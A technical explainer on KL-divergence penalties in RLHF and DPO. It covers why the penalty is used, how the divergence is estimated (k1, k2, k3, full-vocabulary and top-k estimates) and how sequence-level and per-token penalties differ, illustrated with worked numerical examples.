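# KL regularisation in RLHF and DPO: sequence-level and per-token penalties and reward over-optimisation

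## What is the KL penalty, and why is it added?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A second model learns to predict those judgements as a numerical score, the reward, and training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. In the classic form of RLHF, developers subtract from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty grows as the model's responses become less like those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. A coefficient, β, sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence from the reference model.

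### The training pipeline

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in y. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, π_θ, where θ are its adjustable parameters.

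Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the pipeline for InstructGPT, an OpenAI system built on GPT-3. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict those answers token by token. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from every pair in each ranking. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, its loss was

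−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Only differences enter the loss, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

The last step is reinforcement learning by policy gradient. The model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for tokens in those that scored worse. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. Because that recent version keeps changing, many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. The KL penalty is added to keep the policy close to a fixed reference.

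### Two directions of divergence

For two distributions P and Q over responses,

KL(P‖Q) = E[log P(y) − log Q(y)], with y sampled from P.

The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over samples from P, of the log ratio of each sample's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

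Reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), averages over samples from the policy π_θ, and is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy π_ref would rarely produce. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), averages over the reference policy's samples, and is large when the policy very rarely produces responses that are common under the reference policy. RLHF uses reverse KL, which can be estimated from the samples that training already draws from the policy, using the probabilities that both models assign to them. Practitioners can choose among several estimators.

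The objective is then

J(π_θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

Maximising the KL-penalised objective amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a modified reward, r(x, y) − β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The logarithm is the log-ratio of the response.

### From melodies to InstructGPT

The penalty predates RLHF on language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it in *Sequence Tutor* from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues reward while staying near a prior policy. They trained models to generate melodies and molecules, using hand-written rules as rewards. A network trained on 30,000 songs repeated notes far too often, so they rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory and penalised divergence from the original network. Their objective was E[r]/c − KL, which is the expression above with c in place of β, up to an overall scale. The share of notes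 in excessively repeated stretches fell from 63% to well under 1%.

The same experiment included a comparison run trained on the music rules alone, with no prior. By the end, the original network assigned each note in that run's melodies an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would give. Training on the rules had erased nearly everything the network had learned from real songs. Jaques and colleagues wanted to prevent this because they did not think their rules fully described good music.

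In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, using a reward model fitted to human choices among four continuations. With 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's output to the original's 86% of the time for vivid description and 88% for positive sentiment. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during these runs to hold the divergence near 6 nats for description and 10 for sentiment, on continuations of about 24 tokens. At 10 nats, continuations sampled from the policy are typically about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference.

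Ouyang and colleagues used the same construction for InstructGPT, with the SFT model as the reference. Their "per-token KL penalty" deducts an amount at each token, and these amounts add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, which appears in their written objective.

### What the penalty is supposed to do

The most visible purpose of the KL penalty is to keep text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge style only and relied on the penalty for "coherence and topicality". When they removed it and trained the model against a sentiment classifier, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A bug in their code once flipped the sign of the reward but left the model regularised towards natural language. The model learned to write sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, and the penalty kept that text fluent but did not prevent the explicit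 content.

The penalty is also meant to keep the policy's responses within the range where the reward model is valid, a reason given by Ziegler and colleagues. The reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data, which in the simplest set-up comes from the reference policy. As the policy drifts from the reference, the reward model has to score responses unlike any that labellers compared. Collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy also addresses this problem, but it makes the system more complicated.

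In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that the KL penalty keeps the policy's responses varied. Without it, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or shares it among responses that tie. This happens even with better exploration or a perfect reward, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the expected reward. Korbak and colleagues argue that variety matters even for a task such as translation, where a single best answer might seem enough, because a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty and the single most probable output is often poor.

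Reverse KL includes an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability out, but this bonus alone is not enough to keep the output coherent. When Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus without the rest of the KL term, the output was still gibberish. The reference policy adds information about which varied responses are plausible text.

The claim that the penalty stabilises training has less support. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that practitioners watch the divergence during a run because a very large value usually means there is a bug or a broken model. He also reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents to use a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and his team left it out.

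The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its old abilities. Even with it, InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text. One likely reason for the declines is that the penalty only measures drift on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so behaviour on other kinds of text can still change.

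### The policy that maximises the objective

The regularised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β·log π*(y|x) − β·log π_ref(y|x) + β·log Z(x).

Put this in place of the reward in J. The log π_ref terms cancel, and for a given prompt what remains is

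J = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π_θ‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π_θ equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows in a short proof. The penalty measures the policy's divergence from π_ref, but maximising the whole objective minimises its divergence from π*. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the same rearrangement, with the reward written in terms of the policy.

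Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.6, 0.3·e ≈ 0.815 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are about 0.279, 0.378 and 0.343.

| | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | No penalty |
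|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.946 | 1 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Forward KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.27 | 3.75 | infinite |

At β = 1 the policy doubles its expected reward and still gives all three responses regularly. At β = 0.25 it gives C almost every time. A policy that always gave C would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30 at β = 1, which is worse than the untrained policy's 0.50. At β = 0.25 it would score 1.42, against 1.44 for the optimum, so losing the last of the variety would barely lower the score.

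As the last two rows of the table show, always answering C gives a reverse KL of only 2.30 nats, or ln(1/0.1), because the reference policy already gave C a probability of 0.1, whereas forward KL becomes infinite as soon as A or B drops out entirely. A reverse-KL penalty therefore stays finite when the policy narrows to something the reference policy would sometimes have written anyway.

The reward and β enter the formula only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward model. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the resulting policy. The formula also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

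Training approaches π* but may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the PPO policy's reward was clearly lower than the optimum at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

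Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of some evidence and normalises the product to get a posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that the formula for π* should be understood in the same way, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π* as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, so π* is the distribution of the reference policy's texts given that they are inoffensive. On this view, fine-tuning with the penalty is variational inference, which searches for the closest available approximation to a posterior that is too complicated to compute directly.

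On this reading, β determines how much weight the evidence gets. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty gives a modest update, while an extremely weak one leads the model to treat the reward as "absolute truth".

Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term. Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises KL(π*‖π_θ) and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable with those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning. This is decent evidence that the divergence term keeps the text fluent and varied. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on choices such as the value of β. They also do not explain why reward grows roughly in line with the square root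 of the divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

### Reward over-optimisation

A Bayesian update is only as reliable as its evidence, which here comes from a reward model that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "at best a proxy objective". Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the learned score that training optimises, from the gold reward, a score that represents what people want. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward continues to rise while the gold reward falls. Ouyang and colleagues say they added the KL penalty to mitigate this.

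The three responses above illustrate it. Suppose the reward model is wrong about C, and the gold rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0. The reference policy has an expected gold reward of 0.30. The optimum at β = 1 reaches 0.38, because training has moved probability from A to B as well as to C. At β = 0.25 the gold reward drops to 0.05, while the proxy reward rises from 1.06 to 1.94. The stronger penalty gives the better policy here, but it contains no information about which of the reward model's scores is wrong, so it restrains the move towards B, which people want, by the same rule as the move towards C.

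## How is the divergence between two language models measured?

Nobody can compute KL(π_θ‖π_ref) exactly for modern language models, so training relies on estimates from sampled responses. These estimates differ in accuracy and memory use, and most work token by token. A short proof shows why per-token measurements can give the right value for whole responses.

### From whole responses to single tokens

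Write a response as tokens y_1, …, y_T, counting the end-of-response marker as a token, and write y_<t for the prefix, the tokens before position t. Because token probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of the response is a sum:

log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = ρ_1 + ρ_2 + … + ρ_T,

where ρ_t = log π_θ(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t).

The KL divergence between the two distributions over responses, or sequence KL, is the average of this sum when the policy writes the responses. To find the average of ρ_t, first hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, which the policy picks with probability π_θ(v|x, y_<t) for each token v in the vocabulary:

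E[ρ_t | y_<t] = Σ_v π_θ(v|x, y_<t)·log(π_θ(v|x, y_<t)/π_ref(v|x, y_<t)).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. Call it KL_t. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_T], with y sampled from π_θ.

Tang and Munos (2025) state the identity in this form in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Sequence KL therefore equals summed next-token KL, but their gradients can still differ, depending on how the training code differentiates the sum.

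### A two-token model

Suppose every response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After A, the policy and the reference policy give the same probabilities for the second token. After B, the second token is C or D. The policy gives these 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives 0.5 to each.

The next-token KL is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats after B and zero after A. If both models pick B half the time, the first token adds nothing, and the sequence KL is 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184 nats. Summing over whole responses gives the same answer. The policy writes BC with probability 0.45 and BD with probability 0.05, the reference policy writes each with probability 0.25, and 0.45·ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.184 nats.

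The prefixes at which next-token KL is measured must come from the policy. Suppose the policy picks B 90% of the time instead. The first token now has a KL of 0.368 as well, and the sequence KL is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.699. Responses sampled from the reference policy would reach B only half the time, so measuring next-token KL along them would give 0.552, which is not the KL divergence in either direction.

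### Why the exact total is out of reach

Summing over every response is practical when there are only four, but a modern language model has far too many. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give vocabulary sizes of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With 130,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10^15 possible three-token responses and more than 10^500 possible hundred-token responses. If response length is unlimited, the sum has infinitely many terms (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

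The exact KL can be computed for some very simple models. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tests estimators against the exact value on a model that generates strings of zeros and ones, in which the next digit depends only on how many ones have come before. The chain rule then requires only the probability of each count. This shortcut isn't available for a neural language model, because its next-token distribution can differ for every prefix.

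The exact divergence at any one prefix, KL_t, is easy to compute. A single pass through each model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and KL_t sums one term for each. The divergence over whole responses is hard to compute only because there are so many prefixes, and sampling responses from the policy avoids enumerating them all.

### Estimates from the sampled token alone

The cheapest estimates use only the probabilities that the two models gave to the token the policy actually picked. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, defined three of them:

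k1 = log(π_θ/π_ref)

k2 = k1²/2

k3 = π_ref/π_θ − 1 + k1

An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many samples and the true value. Its variance measures how widely individual estimates spread around that average, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so it is unbiased by definition. It is also noisy, because it is negative whenever the reference policy gave the sampled token a higher probability than the policy did.

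k2 is never negative, but it is biased. The bias is small when the two models are close. Under the policy's own samples, π_ref/π_θ has an average of 1 (provided the policy gives some probability to everything the reference policy might write). That ratio equals e^(−k1), which is roughly 1 − k1 + k1²/2 when k1 is small, so the averages of k1 and k1²/2 must nearly match. For larger log-ratios the terms left out of this approximation matter.

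k3 adds π_ref/π_θ − 1 to k1. The added term averages zero, so k3 is unbiased too. It tends to be high when k1 is low, which can cancel some of the noise, and statisticians call such a term a control variate. k3 is never negative, because log z is never greater than z − 1.

Schulman compared k1, k2 and k3 on ten million samples from a pair of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. Reducing the standard error to about 10% of the true value would take 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, k2 and k3 nearly lost their advantage, with standard deviations of 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value against 2 for k1, and the bias of k2 rose to 25%. Tang and Munos found the same trade-off in a small tabular test, where k2 had a lower error than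 k1 when samples were few, but its error stopped falling as samples accumulated.

Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2. Its advantage over k1 is less certain. After B in the two-token model, the estimators behave as follows.

| | If the token is C (probability 0.9) | If the token is D (probability 0.1) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
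| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true value, while k2 is 23% too low. k3 is slightly noisier than k1. Amini and colleagues give the formulas that explain this. They show that the covariance between k1 and the added term is −[KL(π_θ‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_θ)]. It follows that k3 has a lower variance than k1 only when the variance of π_ref/π_θ is less than twice the sum of the two divergences. Here that variance is 1.778 and twice the sum is 1.758, so k3 just misses.

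k3 can also be far less precise than k1. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models was 6.76 nats. When each estimate used one continuation per prompt and averaged over the prompts, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. k3 also averaged 6.28, although in theory it is unbiased. Both problems came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the fine-tuned one almost never did. When one of these rare reviews is sampled, π_ref/π_θ is very large. Amini and colleagues attributed the bias to numerical instability in computing this ratio. Using the best multiplier for the control variate, instead of Schulman's 1, removed the instability but made the estimate no more precise than k1.

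This test applied k3 to whole responses, whereas training code usually applies it to each token and adds up the results, as Shah and colleagues do. The two procedures give the same total for k1, but can give very different totals for k2 and k3. For example, if a response has 100 tokens, each with a log-ratio of −0.1, the whole response has a log-ratio of −10. Adding up k3 over the tokens gives about 0.52, while applying it to the whole response gives e^10 − 11, or about 22,000. Both versions of k3 are unbiased in theory, but the whole-response version depends on very rare, very large values. Amini and colleagues' result is therefore a strong reason to be wary of k3 on whole responses, but a much weaker reason to be wary of the per-token version in common use.

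### Estimates from the whole next-token distribution

At each position, both models compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a full-vocabulary estimate uses all of these instead of only the sampled token's. It computes KL_t exactly at each position of a response sampled from the policy, then adds up the results. The total is still an estimate because it depends on which prefixes the policy sampled, but the term at each position no longer depends on which token the policy sampled there.

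Amini and colleagues derive this as a Rao–Blackwellised estimator. Rao–Blackwellisation replaces a noisy quantity, here ρ_t, with its average given some known information, here the prefix. The estimator is unbiased because averaging ρ_t in two steps gives the same result as averaging it in one. It is also never negative, because every KL_t is zero or more.

In the original two-token model, where A and B are equally likely, the Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0 after A and 0.368 after B. Its standard deviation for a whole response is 0.184, compared with 0.501 for k1. On the film reviews, its standard deviation was 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1, so it had about half the variance.

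Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the variance of this estimate never exceeds that of k1. This is true at each individual position, but it can fail for the total because k1's errors at different positions sometimes cancel. Suppose the policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, against 0.5 each for the reference policy, and always writes C next. Let the reference policy give C a probability of 1 after A and 1/9 after B. Both possible responses are then exactly 1.8 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy, so k1 returns the correct 0.588 nats every time. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate returns 0.368 for AC and 2.565 for BC. This exact cancellation is contrived, and the film-review result is good evidence that the estimator usually helps.

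Memory is a bigger obstacle than time to calculating the divergence exactly during training, and Zhang and Ba reject the exact calculation for this reason. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 130,000, storing both models' next-token values at two bytes each takes about 520 megabytes, while storing only the sampled tokens' values takes about 4 kilobytes. Amini and colleagues point out that generating a token already requires a calculation over the whole vocabulary, so the extra sum does not change how the running time grows.

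Zhang and Ba propose a compromise, the top-k estimate (k is a number of tokens, unrelated to k1, k2 and k3). At each position, it computes the terms of KL_t exactly for the k tokens that are most probable under the policy. It then draws one of the remaining tokens in proportion to the policy's probabilities and multiplies that token's log-ratio by the total probability of the remaining tokens. On average, this product equals the sum of the missing terms, so the estimate is unbiased for any k. With k = 32, the stored values for the same response take about 128 kilobytes, plus a list of the corresponding tokens.

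Truncated KL is a simpler version that is biased because it leaves out the remainder. After B in the two-token model, keeping only the top token gives 0.9·ln 1.8 = 0.529 nats, which is 44% too high because the missing term for D is negative. The bias shrinks as k grows because the remainder holds less probability. Zhang and Ba suggest including the sampled token when k is small and considering truncated KL when k is large.

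| Estimate of sequence KL | Bias | Can it be negative? | Values stored per position, per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1, summed | None | Yes | 1 |
| k2, summed | Small when the models are close | No | 1 |
| k3, summed | None | No | 1 |
| Top-k with a sampled remainder | None | Yes | k, plus 1 for the sampled token |
| Truncated KL | Depends on the remainder | Yes | k |
| Full vocabulary (Rao–Blackwellised) | None | No | The whole vocabulary |

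### Reading a reported figure

A reported KL may be a total for each response or a mean per token. Ziegler and colleagues' 10 nats on continuations of about 24 tokens is roughly 0.42 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, the same total is 0.01 nats per token, and the two models would be hard to tell apart at most positions. *Regularization*, a chapter of Lambert's book, gives sample code for two estimates of the total. One adds up the log-ratios of the sampled tokens in each response. The other adds up the KL between the full distributions at every position and divides by the number of responses, not tokens.

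A mean per token can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 190, and each has a total of 2 nats. Averaging within each response first and then across the two gives 0.105 nats per token. Dividing all 4 nats by all 200 tokens gives 0.02.

Response length also affects the measured divergence during training. If the policy diverges by a steady 0.01 nats per token, the total rises from 2 to 20 nats as responses grow from 200 to 2,000 tokens, even though the models are no further apart at a typical position. The mean per token can also mislead, because it can fall when the policy adds long stretches of text on which the two models agree.

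Negative k1 averages are normal in small samples. In the original two-token model, the response BD has a log-ratio of −1.609, and about 11.5% of batches of ten responses have a negative average. The true KL cannot be below zero, so an average that stays negative over many thousands of responses usually means that the responses did not come from the distribution whose probabilities went into the formula.

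Sampling temperature can cause this. A temperature above 1 flattens the next-token distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. At a temperature of 2, the policy's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after B become 0.75 and 0.25. If the code still scores these samples with the original 0.9 and 0.1, k1 averages 0.038 nats and k3 averages 0.705, while the true KL divergence is 0.368 for the original policy and 0.131 for the flattened one. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that if the tokens come from any other source, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither KL divergence. Comparing k1 and k3 is a useful check, because their averages should converge when the samples are correctly matched.

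Truncated sampling causes a similar mismatch. Many systems never pick the least probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the policy in the two-token model would always write C after B. If k1 and k3 were computed from the original probabilities, k1 would be 0.588 every time and k3 would be 0.143. Correcting the policy's probabilities to 1 and 0 changes k1 to ln 2 = 0.693, the true KL of the truncated policy. k3 is still wrong at 0.193, because its added term no longer averages zero when the policy never writes a token that the reference policy could write.

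Training code also reuses responses from a slightly older version of the policy, π_old. Amini and colleagues found that widely used PPO libraries then estimate the average of log(π_old/π_ref), reweighted to the current policy. The true KL is that average plus KL(π_θ‖π_old), so the reported figure omits the policy's drift since π_old wrote the responses. Zhang and Ba correct for an outdated sampler by weighting each token's estimate by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the sampler. This corrects the average at a given prefix, but the prefixes still occur with the frequencies of the older policy. A full correction multiplies the ratios across the whole response, but Shah and colleagues caution that this product has very high variance for long responses.

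## How do sequence-level and per-token penalties differ in what they punish?

A sequence-level penalty penalises each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. A per-token penalty penalises each token only for the divergence at its own position. Because sequence KL equals summed next-token KL, the two penalties can show the same value on a training chart but move the policy in different directions. Researchers also use "per-token" in at least four ways, which adds to the confusion.

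### Four meanings of "per-token"

| What is per-token | What the training code does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payment | Deducts β·ρ_t from the reward at each token | A sequence-level penalty, if later deductions count against earlier tokens |
| The gradient | Adds an estimate of KL_t to the loss at each position | A per-token penalty |
| The average | Divides the summed divergence by the number of tokens | A weaker charge on each token of a long response |
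| The coefficient | Uses a different β at each position | A tighter hold on some positions than on others |

One algorithm can combine several of these. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, applies the k3 estimator of KL to each token as a loss, then averages over the response. InstructGPT's "per-token KL penalty" refers only to subtracting the penalty from the reward at each token.

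### How InstructGPT's deductions add up

Policy-gradient training weights each token by its return, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. In PPO, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, write it, the reward at token t is r_t − β·ρ_t. The reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so without discounting the return from token n is

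G_n = r(x, y) − β·(ρ_n + ρ_{n+1} + … + ρ_T).

Suppose a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. A sequence-level penalty deducts 0.6β, 0.4β and 0.5β from their returns, whereas a per-token penalty deducts 0.2β, −0.1β and 0.5β. The reference policy assigned the second token a higher probability than the policy did, so the per-token penalty gives it a small bonus. The sequence-level penalty penalises it because of the token that follows.

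Zhang and Ba class InstructGPT's penalty as sequence-level and describe it as subtracting the log-ratio of the whole response from the score. With this penalty, the update for token n also includes the log-ratios of earlier tokens. Those are fixed before the policy picks token n, so they add noise to the gradient without changing its average. Applying the penalty token by token removes this noise.

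Discounting reduces the effect of later penalties and rewards on a token's return. With a discount factor γ, a penalty k tokens later is multiplied by γ^k. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens later counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 tokens later for less than 1%. At γ = 0, each token's return would include only its own penalty, but the score at the end of the response would no longer affect earlier tokens.

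PPO also uses a value model, which predicts the return from each prefix. Subtracting this prediction from the return reduces noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the prediction does not depend on which token the policy picks next. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) proves this for any baseline with this property. Many implementations also replace part of the observed return with the value model's predictions. The penalty on token n then depends partly on predicted divergence, so errors in the prediction become errors in the penalty.

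### Deriving the two gradients

Write g_n for ∇log π_θ(y_n|x, y_<n), the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make token n more probable. At a given prefix, g_n averages to zero over the policy's choices, because

Σ_v π_θ(v)·∇log π_θ(v) = Σ_v ∇π_θ(v) = ∇1 = 0.

Let L(y) = ρ_1 + … + ρ_T be the log-ratio of the response. Sequence KL is the sum of π_θ(y|x)·L(y) over all responses, and the product rule gives

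∇KL = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x)·L(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y|x)·∇L(y).

The reference policy does not depend on θ, so ∇L(y) is just ∇log π_θ(y|x), and the second sum is zero. In the first sum, ∇π_θ equals π_θ·∇log π_θ, and ∇log π_θ(y|x) is g_1 + … + g_T. Therefore

∇KL = E[(ρ_1 + … + ρ_T)·(g_1 + … + g_T)].

Multiplying out gives a product ρ_t·g_n for every pair of positions. When t comes before n, the product averages to zero, since ρ_t has its value before the policy picks token n. What remains is the sequence-level gradient:

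∇KL = E[Σ_n (ρ_n + ρ_{n+1} + … + ρ_T)·g_n].

The per-token gradient comes from differentiating KL_n at each prefix while treating the prefix as given. The same steps, applied to a single token, give an average of ρ_n·g_n at that prefix. Adding up the positions gives

per-token gradient = E[Σ_n ρ_n·g_n].

A change in the parameters alters sequence KL by changing both the next-token distribution at each prefix and how often the policy reaches each prefix. The per-token gradient leaves out the second effect, which contributes E[Σ_n (ρ_{n+1} + … + ρ_T)·g_n], so it is only part of the gradient of the KL-regularised objective. Tang and Munos derive this split, and Zhang and Ba compare the two gradients.

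The missing term depends on how much the expected later divergence varies with the choice of token. If every choice at position n leads to the same expected later divergence, the term is zero on average, however large that divergence is. Ending a response, for example, adds no further divergence, while continuing for 200 tokens at 0.01 nats each adds 2 nats, a penalty of 0.2 units of reward at β = 0.1. Only the sequence-level penalty counts this against the decision to continue.

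### The effect on a first token

In the original two-token example, A and B are equally likely under both the policy and the reference model. The two diverge only after B, where the policy picks C 90% of the time.

The first token's log-ratio is zero whether the policy samples A or B, so the per-token gradient on that choice is zero. The sequence-level gradient also includes the log-ratio of the tokens after B, which averages 0.368 nats. With respect to the log odds of B, this gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.092. Minimising the sequence-level divergence therefore makes B less probable, even though the policy and the reference policy assign the same probabilities to the first token.

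If training applied only the penalty and kept the second-token probabilities fixed, the sequence-level form would lower the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.41, reducing sequence KL from 0.184 to 0.167 nats. The per-token form would leave the probability of B at 0.5.

### Where training settles

Now suppose training can change the probabilities of both tokens. The reward is 1 for BC and 0 for any other response, and β = 0.5. The policy starts at the reference probabilities of 0.5 for each choice, and both models still assign the same probabilities to what follows A.

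The second token is the last, so the sequence-level and per-token penalties have the same effect on it. After B, the odds of C against D become e^(1/0.5) = 7.39, which gives C a probability of 0.88. The KL divergence at that position is 0.328 nats.

The two penalties give different probabilities for the first token. Under the per-token penalty, B is worth its expected reward of 0.881, and A is worth zero. The odds of B against A become e^(0.881/0.5) = 5.82, so B has a probability of 0.85. Under the sequence-level penalty, B is worth 0.881 − 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.717, because the penalty for choosing B includes the later divergence. The odds fall to e^(0.717/0.5) = 4.19, and B has a probability of 0.81. The sequence-level result matches the formula for π*, which gives weights of 0.5 for A, 1.847 for BC and 0.25 for BD.

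| | Probability of B | Expected reward | Sequence KL (nats) | Reward − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | 0.81 | 0.711 | 0.468 | 0.477 |
| Per-token | 0.85 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.474 |

The per-token policy earns more reward, but diverges further and scores slightly lower on the objective. Most of this gap arises because the per-token penalty is weaker. Raising its β to 0.55 brings the reward to 0.711 at a divergence of 0.471 nats, almost the same trade-off as the sequence-level optimum. Adjusting β can't always match the two so closely, because an early choice in a long response may determine whether the policy diverges from the reference model over hundreds of later tokens or hardly any.

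The per-token penalty is also not the gradient of any single function. In this model, making B more probable increases the penalty's pull on the second token, because the policy visits that position more often, but changing the second token's probabilities does not affect the pull on the first. If both pulls were derivatives of one function, these two effects would be equal.

### When later divergence is small

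Close to the reference policy, the missing term shrinks faster than the rest of the gradient. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for steering vectors, which are adjustments, one per position, added to a frozen model's internal values just before it computes next-token probabilities. The paper splits the gradient at position t into an own-position part and a suffix part, which is the missing term. The size of the suffix part is at most a constant times the sum of the squared lengths of the later vectors, while the own-position part shrinks only in proportion to the length of the vector at t.

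The two-token model shows why. If the policy gives C a probability of 0.6 after B, its log odds differ from the reference policy's by 0.405, and the divergence is 0.020 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.55 halves the gap in log odds and roughly halves the pull on the second token. It also reduces the divergence to 0.005 nats, a quarter as much, and the penalty on B for later divergence falls in the same proportion.

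Entesari and colleagues' proof does not cover trained weights, which affect every position at once, but the same reasoning about small changes applies because KL is quadratic near zero in the weights too. A more important limit is that the result holds only for a fixed response length. If 1,000 later tokens each add 0.005 nats, they add 5 nats in total, even though the models nearly agree at each of those tokens.

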